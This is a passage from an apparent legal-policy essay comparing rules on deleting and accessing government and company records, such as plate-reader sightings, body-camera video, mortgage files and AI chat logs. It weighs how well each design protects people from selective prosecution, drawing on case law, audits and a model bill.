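A retention limit makes the bad-faith rule harsher for defendants, because a police force that deletes footage after 30 days can nearly always cite its schedule as proof of good faith. In *Illinois v. Fisher* (2004), Chicago police destroyed the cocaine in a drugs case after the defendant had spent more than ten years on the run, although his request to examine the evidence was still open. The Court found no bad faith, partly because the police had followed their normal procedures. The Alameda County District Attorney's *Gathering, Preserving, and Authenticating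 Evidence*, a collection of case law, cites California decisions from 2020 and 2021 that apply the same tests.

The limits discussed here would not have affected the evidence in Youngblood's case, because retention rules routinely exempt criminal case files. Alibi evidence that nobody yet knows they will need is a harder problem. A person charged eleven months after a burglary may have driven past a camera across town that night, but a 21-day limit would have erased the record long before the charge. Private records can fill some of these gaps. Google now stores location histories on users' phones, so a person can keep that record for years and produce it if it helps.

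### The drivers whom nobody charged

A retention limit meant to prevent selective prosecution can also make it harder to prove. Under *Armstrong*, a defendant who alleges selective prosecution has to point to people who did the same thing and were not prosecuted, and the limit may have erased the records of those people.

Suppose a city's cameras photograph 10,000 drivers in a year doing 40 or more in a 30 zone, and the city charges 20 of them. Of the 10,000, 100 have signed a petition against the mayor, and 8 of the signers are among the 20 charged. With all the photographs, a signer's lawyer can show that the city charged 8 per cent of the signers and 0.12 per cent of everyone else, a ratio of about 66 to 1. If the city had picked drivers at random, the chance of choosing eight or more signers would be less than one in a billion. The lawyer can also find named drivers who went as fast as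 the client and were not charged.

Now suppose the city deletes photographs after thirty days unless it needs them as evidence, and brings the charges four months later. The 20 photographs of the accused survive because they are evidence, but the other 9,980 are deleted. The usual exception for evidence preserves the proof against everyone the city charged, but not the proof that it let others off. The city can now say that the 20 were the fastest drivers, or that people who sign petitions live near that road, and nobody can check. North Carolina's rules have the same imbalance. Police can request that plate data be preserved, but the statute lists no equivalent request for a defendant.

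One reply is that the city could keep counts of drivers without their names. Before erasing a photograph, the software could add one to the matching count in a table sorted by road, month, speed, whether the plate was legible and whether the city brought a charge. The signer could then learn that, say, 600 drivers with legible plates went as fast as she did on that road, and that the city charged three of them. This answers part of the Supreme Court's objection in *Bass* to raw statistics, because the 600 drivers are comparable to her. It would also stop the city from claiming that it charges everyone at that speed.

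The table would not show why the city chose her. To count signers among the 597 who went free, the city would have had to record each driver's politics before deleting the photographs, and that record would be more dangerous than the photographs. Counts work better for race, because courts already use statistics on it and an agency may have a lawful reason to record it. The counts also have to be coarse, since a row for a single driver going 71 at three in the morning may identify someone.

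A small sealed sample would replace much of the evidence lost by deleting the photographs. A court or an outside auditor could hold a random 2 per cent of the uncharged photographs until the limitation period ended, with no access for the city. The sample would contain about 200 photographs, perhaps two of them of signers. If the city claimed that signers made up 40 per cent of fast drivers, the sample should contain about 80 signers, so finding only two would refute the claim. A driver's only photograph would have a one in fifty chance of being kept, and even then the mayor's staff could not search it.

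Search logs are better evidence of motive than photographs. If an official searched for a hundred petitioners by name in one afternoon, the log can prove it even after every photograph is gone. The log is sensitive because it lists people who interested officials, but it mainly records what officials did. Someone also has to review the logs. The California State Auditor found that the four agencies it reviewed did little or no auditing of their license plate searches, and so could not know whether officers had misused them.

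### Records about officials

Legislators make agencies keep records partly so that officials cannot destroy evidence of their own conduct. Utah, for instance, requires every public body to file a schedule of how long it will keep each kind of record. State of Utah's *Automatic License Plate Readers* found that two police agencies had no schedule for their plate data. Such laws often set minimum periods, which can defeat a limit on how long police keep plate data and so preserve records of ordinary drivers' movements. Sacramento's police kept images for two years, and one reason they gave was a state law that forbids some cities to destroy records sooner. Los Angeles relied on a five-year minimum in its city code.

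Officials can destroy evidence when no one enforces a duty to preserve it, as the CIA did with its interrogation tapes. In 2002 the agency filmed the interrogation of two prisoners at a secret site in Thailand, including waterboarding, a form of simulated drowning. In 2005 a senior CIA officer, Jose Rodriguez, ordered the destruction of 92 tapes. He said he was protecting the people they showed. A special prosecutor investigated, and in 2010 the Justice Department announced that it would not charge anyone for destroying the tapes. Anyone judging the interrogations now has to rely on written accounts, most of them by the CIA.

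Gaps can also arise by accident. In 2014 an administrator in the Marin County sheriff's office, in California, agreed to share license plate images with three branches of the federal immigration agency ICE, and the office kept no record of its own. When his successor checked the list in December 2018, he saw no ICE accounts because the supplier's software hid inactive ones. They reappeared after the supplier changed its display. ICE could not have viewed any images through the inactive accounts, but if it had renewed them, the office would have been sharing drivers' movements without knowing it.

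A government can delete records of the public's movements quickly and still keep records of officials' decisions for years. Two cases support this approach, because neither defendant relied on a mass archive of other people's conduct. Kilmar Abrego Garcia won his case on emails and the dates when agents closed and reopened a file, and Carlos Ayestas's claim rests on an internal memo from a prosecutor's office.

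The same file sometimes records both officials and members of the public. Body-camera footage shows both the officer and the person he stops. The traffic camera that caught the mayor's critic may also have caught the mayor's driver, and if the footage is deleted after thirty days, it can no longer be used against either of them. That is a real loss, though a modest one if people can ask for footage to be kept when they complain about an official.

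Good logs do not help much if misuse goes unpunished. The auditor mentions a Georgia officer who took a bribe to look up a woman's number plate and find out whether she was working undercover. The facts match the case of Nathan Van Buren. The Supreme Court threw out his computer fraud conviction in 2021, holding that the federal law does not cover an officer who misuses a database he is entitled to use.

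### Enforcing every rule by machine

Some people would rather reduce officers' discretion than the records. Fairfax County's police chief, Kevin Davis, credits plate readers with reducing discretionary traffic stops, because officers can act on verified alerts. He gave no figures, but the idea has scholarly support. In *Discretionless Policing* (2007), the law professor Elizabeth Joh argued that automating traffic enforcement could largely end pretext stops, in which an officer uses a minor infraction as an excuse to investigate a driver for something else.

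A machine that fined every speeding driver would leave officials with no speeding offences to hold back. Its records could also be kept only briefly, since the system could erase each picture once the driver had paid.

Penalties that legislators set when few people were caught would be too harsh if AI searches of records caught nearly everyone. A driver who speeds five times a week and pays $200 each time would owe $52,000 a year. If police currently catch one instance in a thousand, speeding once costs 20 cents on average, so even a $5 fine every time would deter drivers far more than the present system does. Lawmakers would have to revise the fines before AI enforcement began.

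They would also have to decide what counts as a breach. In *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?*, Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog and colleagues gave 52 programmers the speed data from one car's commute of about an hour and asked each to write software to issue tickets. Some programs issued no tickets, while others issued one for every reading over the limit. A more detailed legal specification reduced the differences but did not remove them. An advantage of putting the choice in software is that the same choice applies to everyone, and outsiders can inspect it if the government publishes the code.

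Applying the same automated rule to everyone can still produce wrong or unfair results. Australia's "Robodebt" scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, used software to claim back welfare payments. It spread people's annual earnings evenly over the year, so someone who had claimed benefits for six months and worked for the other six appeared to have worked all year. The method was unlawful, and the government had to refund or cancel debts worth well over A$1 billion. In Chicago, ProPublica found in 2022 that speed and red-light cameras had ticketed households in mostly black and Hispanic areas at about twice the rate of those in white areas. The cameras applied the same rules to every car, but road design and the choice of sites affected some neighbourhoods more than others.

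Hartzog, Shay and two co-authors argued in *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* (2015) that lawmakers should deliberately preserve some inefficiency, because the effort and expense of enforcing a law limit abuse and error. Schneier and Penney's worry that perfect enforcement would halt social change also supports preserving some inefficiency. These are good reasons not to automate the enforcement of every rule, but inefficiency also keeps selective enforcement possible.

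Automation is most promising for a few simple rules that a sensor can check, with small fines, a public specification, an easy appeal and no exemptions for official cars. It would do nothing about offences that depend on what someone knew or intended, because a camera cannot show, for example, whether a borrower meant to live in a house.

### Narrowing the law

Strict enforcement might lead legislators to shorten the list of offences. Ulysses Grant said in 1869 that he knew no better way to get bad laws repealed. Legislators could also repeal such laws before strict enforcement begins. Husak, the philosopher who estimated that 70 per cent of adults have committed an imprisonable crime, argued in *Overcriminalization* (2008) that the state should have to justify each criminal law. He thought a law should address a nontrivial harm or evil and punish only wrongful conduct. Many rules about labels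 and containers would fail that test, though civil fines for breaking them might still be reasonable.

Minnesota's repeal of more than a thousand obsolete laws in 2014 shows that a legislature can do this when a governor pushes for it, but laws that nobody defends are easy to repeal. Stuntz's account of why legislators add crimes also explains why they seldom repeal those that voters have heard of, since no legislator wants to have legalised something shortly before a scandal.

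Courts could provide some of the protection against selective prosecution. West Virginia's highest court held in 1992 that a criminal law can lapse through disuse if it forbids something not wrong in itself, people have openly broken it for a long time, and officials have conspicuously declined to enforce it. This rule would protect someone whom an official targets as an enemy under a rarely used law. Few other American courts have adopted it, and judges reasonably object that legislators should decide when a statute is no longer in force.

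A state can also keep a rule but limit what officials may do when someone breaks it. Since 2021, Virginia has barred police from stopping drivers solely for certain minor violations, such as tinted windows, and its courts may not admit evidence from such a stop. The rules still exist, but officers can no longer use them as a pretext for pulling someone over.

Repeal alone would have to go very far to protect people. In the earlier model, an AI search of five years of someone's records had a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one infraction. If legislators repealed half of the rules that this person breaks, the chance would still be 92 per cent. They would have to repeal about 98 per cent of those rules to reduce it to 10 per cent. Repeal does more when combined with deleting records. If the chance of finding an infraction were capped at 10 per cent, halving the infractions would let the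 agency keep its records for about eleven weeks instead of five and a half, which would give detectives a better chance in cases like the Franklin fraud.

Some of the offences most useful for prosecuting political opponents would survive any sensible repeal, because few lawmakers would vote to legalise lying to lenders or to Congress. Letitia James and Adam Schiff were accused of making false statements to lenders, and Comey was accused in his first indictment of lying to Congress. Lawmakers could require clearer proof that a false statement was deliberate and mattered, which would protect people who filled in a form carelessly.

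## Comparing rules on deletion and access

Repealing laws would leave in place many of the offences that officials can most easily use against an opponent, so rules on the records would still matter. Legislators have seven main designs, and how well each works depends on who is trying to abuse the records. A clerk with a grudge can log in but cannot change the rules. The government in office commands the police and appoints many of the people who supervise them. A later government inherits whatever records exist and can change the law.

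### How long records last

A fixed deletion date is the simplest design, because nobody has to decide anything about a particular person. A clerk who looks up a rival finds only records from the past few weeks. But the same date has to apply to everything from shoplifting to murder.

Lawmakers could instead set retention periods by the seriousness of the offence. This works for records that already belong to a case, such as a suspect's fingerprints. But a photograph of a passing car is not tied to an offence, so the agency would have to keep every photograph for the longest period and restrict what officers could use the older ones for. If officers could search the past week for any crime, the past ninety days for violent crimes and the past year for murder, the agency would hold a full year of drivers' movements, and a clerk could search all of it by entering "murder" as the reason.

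Rules graded by the seriousness of the offence also depend on how lawmakers rank offences. If they went by the maximum sentence, lying to a bank on a mortgage application would rank near the top, because federal law allows up to thirty years in prison for it. Prosecutors brought that kind of charge against Letitia James. A short list of violent crimes would be harder to exploit than a ranking by maximum sentence.

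Under targeted preservation, an agency deletes most records quickly but saves those that bear on a particular incident, as the German bill on traffic data and North Carolina's plate reader law both allow. Lawmakers could decide what to save by adapting the search limits in the *Model ALPR Statute*, a draft plate reader law from the Policing Project at New York University (NYU). The draft lets officers search past sightings from cameras near a crime scene, within what it calls a "0.5 square mile radius". Otherwise, they need reasonable suspicion that a camera recorded the vehicle they want.

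Loose limits on which records can be kept would help the government in office. If someone breaks a window during a march, the street becomes a crime scene, and saving that day's sightings from nearby cameras would produce a list of the marchers' cars. Setting an expiry date for the saved sightings and banning their use for any other offence would reduce the danger.

### Who may search, and for what

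The law professors Barry Friedman and Danielle Citron have made a broad American proposal on access. Friedman and Citron (2024), in *Indiscriminate Data Surveillance*, reviewed what Congress did when it confronted mass data collection, from the Privacy Act of 1974 to the 2024 renewal of Section 702, and drew nine rules from that history:

1. The government should disclose what sorts of data surveillance it carries out.
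2. Legislators should authorise it.
3. Agencies should not collect Americans' data indiscriminately.
4. Agencies should use a system only if they can show that it works.
5. Safeguards should limit what agencies collect and use, and protect political activity.
6. Officials should have some suspicion about a person before they open that person's data.
7. Where possible, a court should judge whether the suspicion is sufficient.
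8. Only national security should justify exceptions.
9. The programme must be constitutional.

Friedman and Citron count retention limits among the safeguards, but none of their nine rules specifies how many days records may be kept. Friedman and Citron also want laws that authorise mass collection to expire unless legislators renew them.

The sixth rule, which requires a predicate for a search, bears most directly on look-back searches. According to Friedman and Citron, when Congress debated the National Security Agency's collection of Americans' phone records, nobody argued for searching them without reasonable suspicion, and the dispute was over who should approve a search. By contrast, police who hold their own database can search it at will.

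Requiring a predicate, such as probable cause, before a search works well when only a few people would fall under suspicion. Friedman and Citron write that probable cause explains why "this person, out of all people" deserves a search. That holds for burglary, which few people commit, but much less for small infractions. About half of American drivers admit to having gone 15 miles an hour over the limit in the past month, so a rule that accepted suspicion of speeding could let officers search the files of half of all drivers. To protect a critic, the rule has to require suspicion of an offence above a set level of seriousness and limit the officer to records that could help to prove it.

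The rule must also cover searches that don't use a name. *Policing, Databases, and Surveillance* (Slobogin, 2019) divides government access to databases into suspect-driven, profile-driven, event-driven, programme-driven and volunteer-driven. An official could ask for every car parked outside an opposition meeting, or for everyone who gave to a cause and filed a late tax return. Lawmakers could require a predicate for any search that returns identifiable people. They could also require a separate reason for each person, because the FBI has searched for thousands of Americans at once on a single justification.

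Sealed storage adds a technical barrier. The agency encrypts each day's records and gives the key to someone outside, such as a court, so officers cannot read anything until the key-holder has seen their grounds for access. The system's designers can also split the key among several holders. In a method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, software draws a random straight line whose height at zero is the key, and gives each holder a different point on the line. Any two points determine the line and reveal the key, but a single point leaves every key possible. Real systems do this with a finite set of numbers. If a court, an auditor and the public defender each held a point, the mayor would need two of them to cooperate to unlock the records.

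Sealing records almost completely prevents a clerk from reading them, but it protects them from the government in office only to the extent that the key-holders are independent. The inspector general of the housing finance agency was supposed to be independent, yet the demand for Adam Schiff's loan files went out in that office's name. Sealing also makes deletion easier, because destroying the key makes every encrypted copy unreadable, including forgotten backups, as long as nobody has saved the key or exported readable copies.

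A tamper-evident log records each search in a way that exposes later changes. For each entry, software computes a short fingerprint, called a hash, from the new entry and the previous fingerprint:

*h*ₙ = H(*h*ₙ₋₁, entryₙ)

Changing an old log entry changes its fingerprint and the fingerprint of every later entry. If the agency sends the latest fingerprint to a court each evening, an official who deletes the record of a search from last month cannot make the log match the fingerprints the court holds.

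An access log helps only if someone reviews it. Friedman's *Private Data/Public Regulation* reports that a legislative audit in Minnesota found "questionable" searches by more than half of the 11,000 law enforcement staff who had used the state's driver database. A clerk has reason to fear such an audit, but a minister who ordered the search may not. An official who searches a private copy of the records leaves no entry in the log.

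The remaining design would bar officials from using evidence of minor offences that they come across by chance. American police may generally use evidence of any crime that they find during a lawful search. German law is stricter about wiretaps. Prosecutors may generally use a recording as evidence of a different offence only if the law would have allowed a wiretap for that offence too. A similar rule for stored records would let detectives search them for a kidnapper's car but stop them from charging an uninvolved driver over an expired inspection sticker.

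Such a bar removes much of the reason for a pretextual search, but it applies only to evidence that reaches a court. Friedman and Citron describe parallel construction, in which police hide from judges how they got a lead. An officer who learns from old records that a critic speeds home every Thursday could wait beside the road and stop the critic without mentioning the records. The bar also still allows serious charges and does not prevent leaks to newspapers.

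### Why deleted data is harder to misuse

The people bound by access rules can later repeal or ignore them, however well the rules are drafted. Deletion avoids this weakness because the records no longer exist to be searched.

Suppose two cities each photograph a driver four times a day. One keeps the sightings for five years under a strict access rule, and the other deletes them after 21 days. If new mayors in both cities then get their councils to repeal these rules, the first mayor can search about 7,300 sightings of the driver the same day, while the second can search only 84. After a year the second mayor would have about 1,500, but none from more than 21 days before the repeal, and the driver would have had notice of the change.

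Defeating a deletion rule also takes more foresight than defeating an access rule. An official can break an access rule on the day he wants to harm someone, but he can only get round a deletion rule by keeping everybody's records before he knows whose he will want.

The concern about repeal has come up in court. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Administration Must Face Lawsuit Over DOGE Data Access* describes a lawsuit over the access that the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), President Trump's cost-cutting team, gained to the personnel agency's data on millions of federal workers. The agency argued that its new permanent security measures made the lawsuit pointless. Judge Denise Cote refused to dismiss it, saying the government could rescind those measures once the case ended.

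New York City chose deletion to protect people from the federal government. Its identity card, IDNYC, is open to all residents whatever their immigration status, and the city kept copies of the documents applicants used to prove their identity, such as foreign passports. EPIC's *NY Court Backs Move to Destroy IDNYC Applications* (2017) reported that the city had issued more than a million cards and was originally supposed to keep the copies for two years. In November 2016, Donald Trump won the presidency after promising mass deportations. The city was due to destroy the copies by the end of that year, and from 7 December it destroyed new applicants' information immediately, according to Fox 5 New York's *Judge*.

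Two Republican members of the state Assembly sued to stop the destruction. In April 2017 the judge ruled for the city but paused his ruling for ten days pending an appeal, the Associated Press (2017) reported. The decision, which the New York State Courts published, deals with the state's freedom of information law, the city charter and a state law on public records. A promise to keep the papers private would have bound only the city, and a federal subpoena or a new mayor might have undone it. But without the papers, the city would find it harder to investigate anyone who obtained a card by fraud.

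This advantage depends on the data actually being deleted, and some agencies disobey deletion rules. In the first survey, about one in five Virginia police forces with plate readers admitted to exceeding the state's retention limit, and a Los Angeles detective kept files that his department had ordered destroyed. Mistaken deletion is also permanent. Legislators can relax an access rule that proves too strict, but they cannot restore deleted footage that would have cleared an innocent driver.

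| Design | Clerk with a grudge | Government in office | Later government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed deletion date | Leaves only recent records to search | Works unless it hoards records in advance | Strong, as it inherits little |
| Periods graded by offence | Weak, as a clerk can type a false reason | Weak, as it can allege a grave offence | Weak, as it inherits the longest archive |
| Preservation after an incident | Strong if a prosecutor or court must approve | Partial, as an incident can be a pretext | Strong, except for what the agency saved |
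| Sealed storage with an outside key-holder | Strong | Depends on the key-holder | Partial, as it can replace the key-holder |
| Predicate before a search | Strong if someone else checks it | Partial, as it may control the checker | Fails on repeal |
| Tamper-evident log | Deters if someone reads it | Useful later as evidence | Does not stop a search |
| Bar on minor offences found by chance | Removes much of the motive | Leaves serious charges and leaks | Fails on repeal |

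### The Data Justice Act

*The Data Justice Act* (Resheff, Witt and colleagues, 2026), a model bill from the Forensic Defense Clinic at NYU's law school, combines most of these designs. Cities, counties and states may adapt it. The bill treats personal data as the individual's property. Officials may use lawfully gathered data only for the purpose the law authorised, so they could not reuse footage from a burglary inquiry to enforce parking rules. Data they gather through bulk surveillance, or buy from a broker without specific legal authority, counts as unlawfully taken, and they must destroy it, so a police archive of everyone's licence plate sightings would be illegal from the start.

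The bill also requires prosecutors to tell defendants what personal data the state collected and how it used the data, requires judges to exclude evidence gathered in breach of its rules, and lets people sue for damages.

Under the bill, when a case ends, the agency must seal lawfully gathered data by sending one copy to the municipal archive and deleting the rest, including backups. A case without charges ends when the prosecutor declines it, when a month passes without investigative activity, or when 90 days pass without an arrest, an arrest warrant or a grand jury presentation, whichever comes first. These rules would make it hard for police to keep an unproven allegation for later use, but they would also seal the evidence in many unsolved murders. The bill sets out how officials may ask a court for sealed data after a conviction, but includes no procedure for detectives to reopen a case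 that ended without charges.

The draft bill is inconsistent about acquittals. After an acquittal, one section requires the state to destroy all the personal data it holds, while another seals the data and lets only the accused reopen it. Sealing is better for someone who alleges selective prosecution. The bill defines personal data so broadly that prosecutors' emails about a defendant would probably count. If the state destroyed those emails after a dismissal, the defendant could lose the evidence of why prosecutors chose her before she could sue.

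The municipal archive would protect the records well against a police clerk, but less well against a mayor who appoints the archivist. To protect personal data from other governments, the bill forbids agencies to give it to federal authorities unless the law requires it.

### Four kinds of record

Plate sightings suit quick deletion, because most of their value to detectives comes within weeks and an incident can justify saving a few.

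Lenders have to keep mortgage files for the life of the loan, but they do not need to keep every page searchable by name for that long. Once the ten-year limitation period ends, a rule could require lenders to seal the borrower's statement about living in the home, while letting a court open it for a civil dispute. Under that rule, Fannie Mae's investigators would have needed a court's approval to open Schiff's 2009 statement in 2025.

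People need time to complain about an officer before the police delete body-camera video. Illinois requires police to keep footage for 90 days and then destroy it, unless someone has flagged the encounter, for example because of a complaint, a use of force or an arrest. Police must keep flagged footage for at least two years. A bar on using footage to pursue minor offences is especially useful for body cameras, because an officer who answers a call about a break-in may film a bag of marijuana on the victim's table.

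AI chat logs can be the most damaging of the four, because someone asking a chatbot for advice may describe both the offence and the reason for it, while a plate sighting seldom shows what a driver intended. Companies rather than agencies hold these logs, and many users want to keep their history. The safest design stores the history only on the user's device or encrypts it with a key only the user holds, though a court might still order the user to hand over the history.

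| Design | Plate sightings | Mortgage files | Body-camera video | AI chat logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed deletion date | Good fit, after one to three weeks | Possible only after repayment | Good fit, after time for complaints | Good fit for chats that users delete |
| Periods graded by offence | Requires a long archive of everyone | Poor fit, as loan fraud carries long sentences | Good fit for flagged footage | Requires a long archive of everyone |
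| Preservation after an incident | Good fit | Adds little, as the lender keeps the file | Good fit | Good fit for named accounts |
| Sealed storage | Workable, but slows urgent searches | Good fit for old statements | Good fit | Good fit if the user holds the key |
| Predicate before a search | Needed for past sightings | The most important protection | Needed for searches by name or face | Needed, preferably as a warrant |
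| Tamper-evident log | Needed | Needed | Needed | Needed at the company |
| Bar on minor offences found by chance | Modest effect | Little effect | Very useful | Very useful |

### Copies, purchases and derived data

Deletion fails most simply when an officer or another force has kept a copy, but private databases can hold copies too. Friedman describes one run by Vigilant, a company owned by Motorola Solutions, which advertised more than 500 billion location records to police. Some came from plate readers on the trucks of firms that repossess cars, and others from police forces, often in return for access to the rest. A force might therefore find its own deleted sightings there a year later. Lawmakers could prevent this by applying the time limit to what officers may search, so that a 21-day rule would cover any plate sighting, whoever holds it.

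Derived data, such as a score for how often a driver breaks rules, is harder for a limit to cover. Even a search index can reveal the text it was built from. In 2023 John Morris and colleagues at Cornell University reported that they had exactly reconstructed 92 per cent of short passages, about two dozen words each, from the embeddings that make them searchable by meaning. An agency that deleted a transcript but kept its embeddings might therefore still hold much of the text.

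A retention limit could require anything derived from a record to expire with it, apart from counts that identify nobody. Trained models are the hardest case, because the agency cannot easily remove one person's data from them. The Data Justice Act would require agencies to destroy models trained on personal data unless a law specifically authorises them. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered something similar when it made Everalbum, a photo app company, delete the algorithms it had developed with its users' photos. But an inspector can enforce such rules only if they know that a model exists, and a score copied into a spreadsheet is easier to hide than a video archive.

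### The order to keep deleted chats

Courts can suspend deletion too. The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in late 2023, and other publishers also sued. OpenAI normally erases a chat from its systems within 30 days after the user deletes it. In January 2025 the magistrate judge, Ona Wang, refused the publishers' request to preserve every log, but asked whether OpenAI could separate or anonymise chats that users had asked it to delete.

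Wang was not satisfied with OpenAI's later answers. On 13 May, in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, Wang (2025) ordered the company to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted", even if a user's request or a privacy law required deletion. She wanted to know whether the deleted chats held a disproportionate share of the evidence of infringement, according to MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025).

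The order covered ordinary ChatGPT users and many business customers who had nothing to do with the lawsuit. OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) explains that the order did not affect customers with a "zero data retention" agreement, because the company never stores their chats and so has nothing to preserve under a legal hold.

OpenAI and the publishers agreed to end OpenAI's ongoing duty to preserve chats on 26 September 2025, after 136 days. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) still requires OpenAI to keep the chats it had already saved, except those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. OpenAI must also keep preserving chats from accounts linked to a list of websites that the publishers named.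 In October, OpenAI said that only a small legal and security team could open the saved chats, and only to meet legal obligations.

OpenAI's ordinary archive was much larger. *When Chats Become Evidence* (Data Privacy and Security Insider, 2026) reports that the company keeps tens of billions of chat logs in the normal course of business, and in January 2026 a judge upheld orders to give the plaintiffs 20 million of them with identifying details removed. In July, *News outlets ask judge to sanction OpenAI in copyright case* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the publishers had asked the court to punish OpenAI for allegedly hiding and destroying evidence. According to *OpenAI приховував докази в судовому процесі щодо авторських прав ChatGPT* (Sizov, 2026, in Ukrainian), they allege that before the lawsuit the company had gathered about 78 million anonymised chats for its own copyright checks.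 If so, copies of chats that users deleted may have remained in a collection those users didn't know about.

Legal holds are necessary because without them, anyone facing a lawsuit could let scheduled deletion destroy the evidence. But this hold covered far more people than its purpose required. Suppose 1 in 1,000 kept chats and 2 in 1,000 deleted chats reproduced an article. Random samples of 100,000 from each group would contain about 100 and 200 such chats, easily enough to show the difference. Preserving a sample would have been enough to answer the judge's question, though the publishers might also have wanted the individual chats as evidence.

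The same thing could happen to a police archive. If drivers sued a city over its plate readers, a judge might order the city to stop deleting sightings, which would create the long record the drivers feared. Judges could limit the harm by requiring the city to keep only a sample or the plaintiffs' own records, sealing what is kept and setting an end date.

### Watching someone from now on

A retention limit does not protect a person whom officials have already chosen and started to watch. Suppose a driver commits, on average, one infraction a year that an agency's cameras and software would detect. If the infractions occur at random, the chance of detecting at least one is about 8 per cent after one month of watching, 39 per cent after six months, 63 per cent after a year (1 − e^(−1)) and 86 per cent after two years.

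A 21-day limit on keeping number-plate records does not stop an official from searching for the same driver every three weeks, about 18 times a year, and copying anything useful before the software deletes it. The official can also put her plate on an alert list, which needs no archive. Even New Hampshire's three-minute limit would not prevent alerts if an officer managed to add her plate to a list of wanted cars.

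The limit does delay him. With five years of records, he would have a 99 per cent chance of finding something about this driver on the first afternoon. With 21 days of records, he has a 6 per cent chance and otherwise has to wait. The election or council vote that made him want to act may be over before he finds anything. The driver can also protect herself by driving more carefully. If she halves her infractions, his chance of finding something over a year falls to 39 per cent.

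Auditors can also spot ongoing monitoring of a person more easily than a single look-back search, which resembles thousands of others in a log. Software can flag a pattern such as 18 searches for the same name by the same officer. The Kansas police chief who followed his former girlfriend left 228 log entries. Lawmakers could require independent approval for a third search for the same person, as the EU's Court of Justice did for the French agency that pursues illegal file-sharing.

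An official willing to charge any critic has better odds. If he watched 100 people like this driver for a year, he could expect to catch about 63 of them, and software could do most of the watching. Lawmakers could require a judge's approval for each person an agency puts on an alert list, much as they already do for wiretaps, with an exception for stolen cars and people wanted on a warrant.
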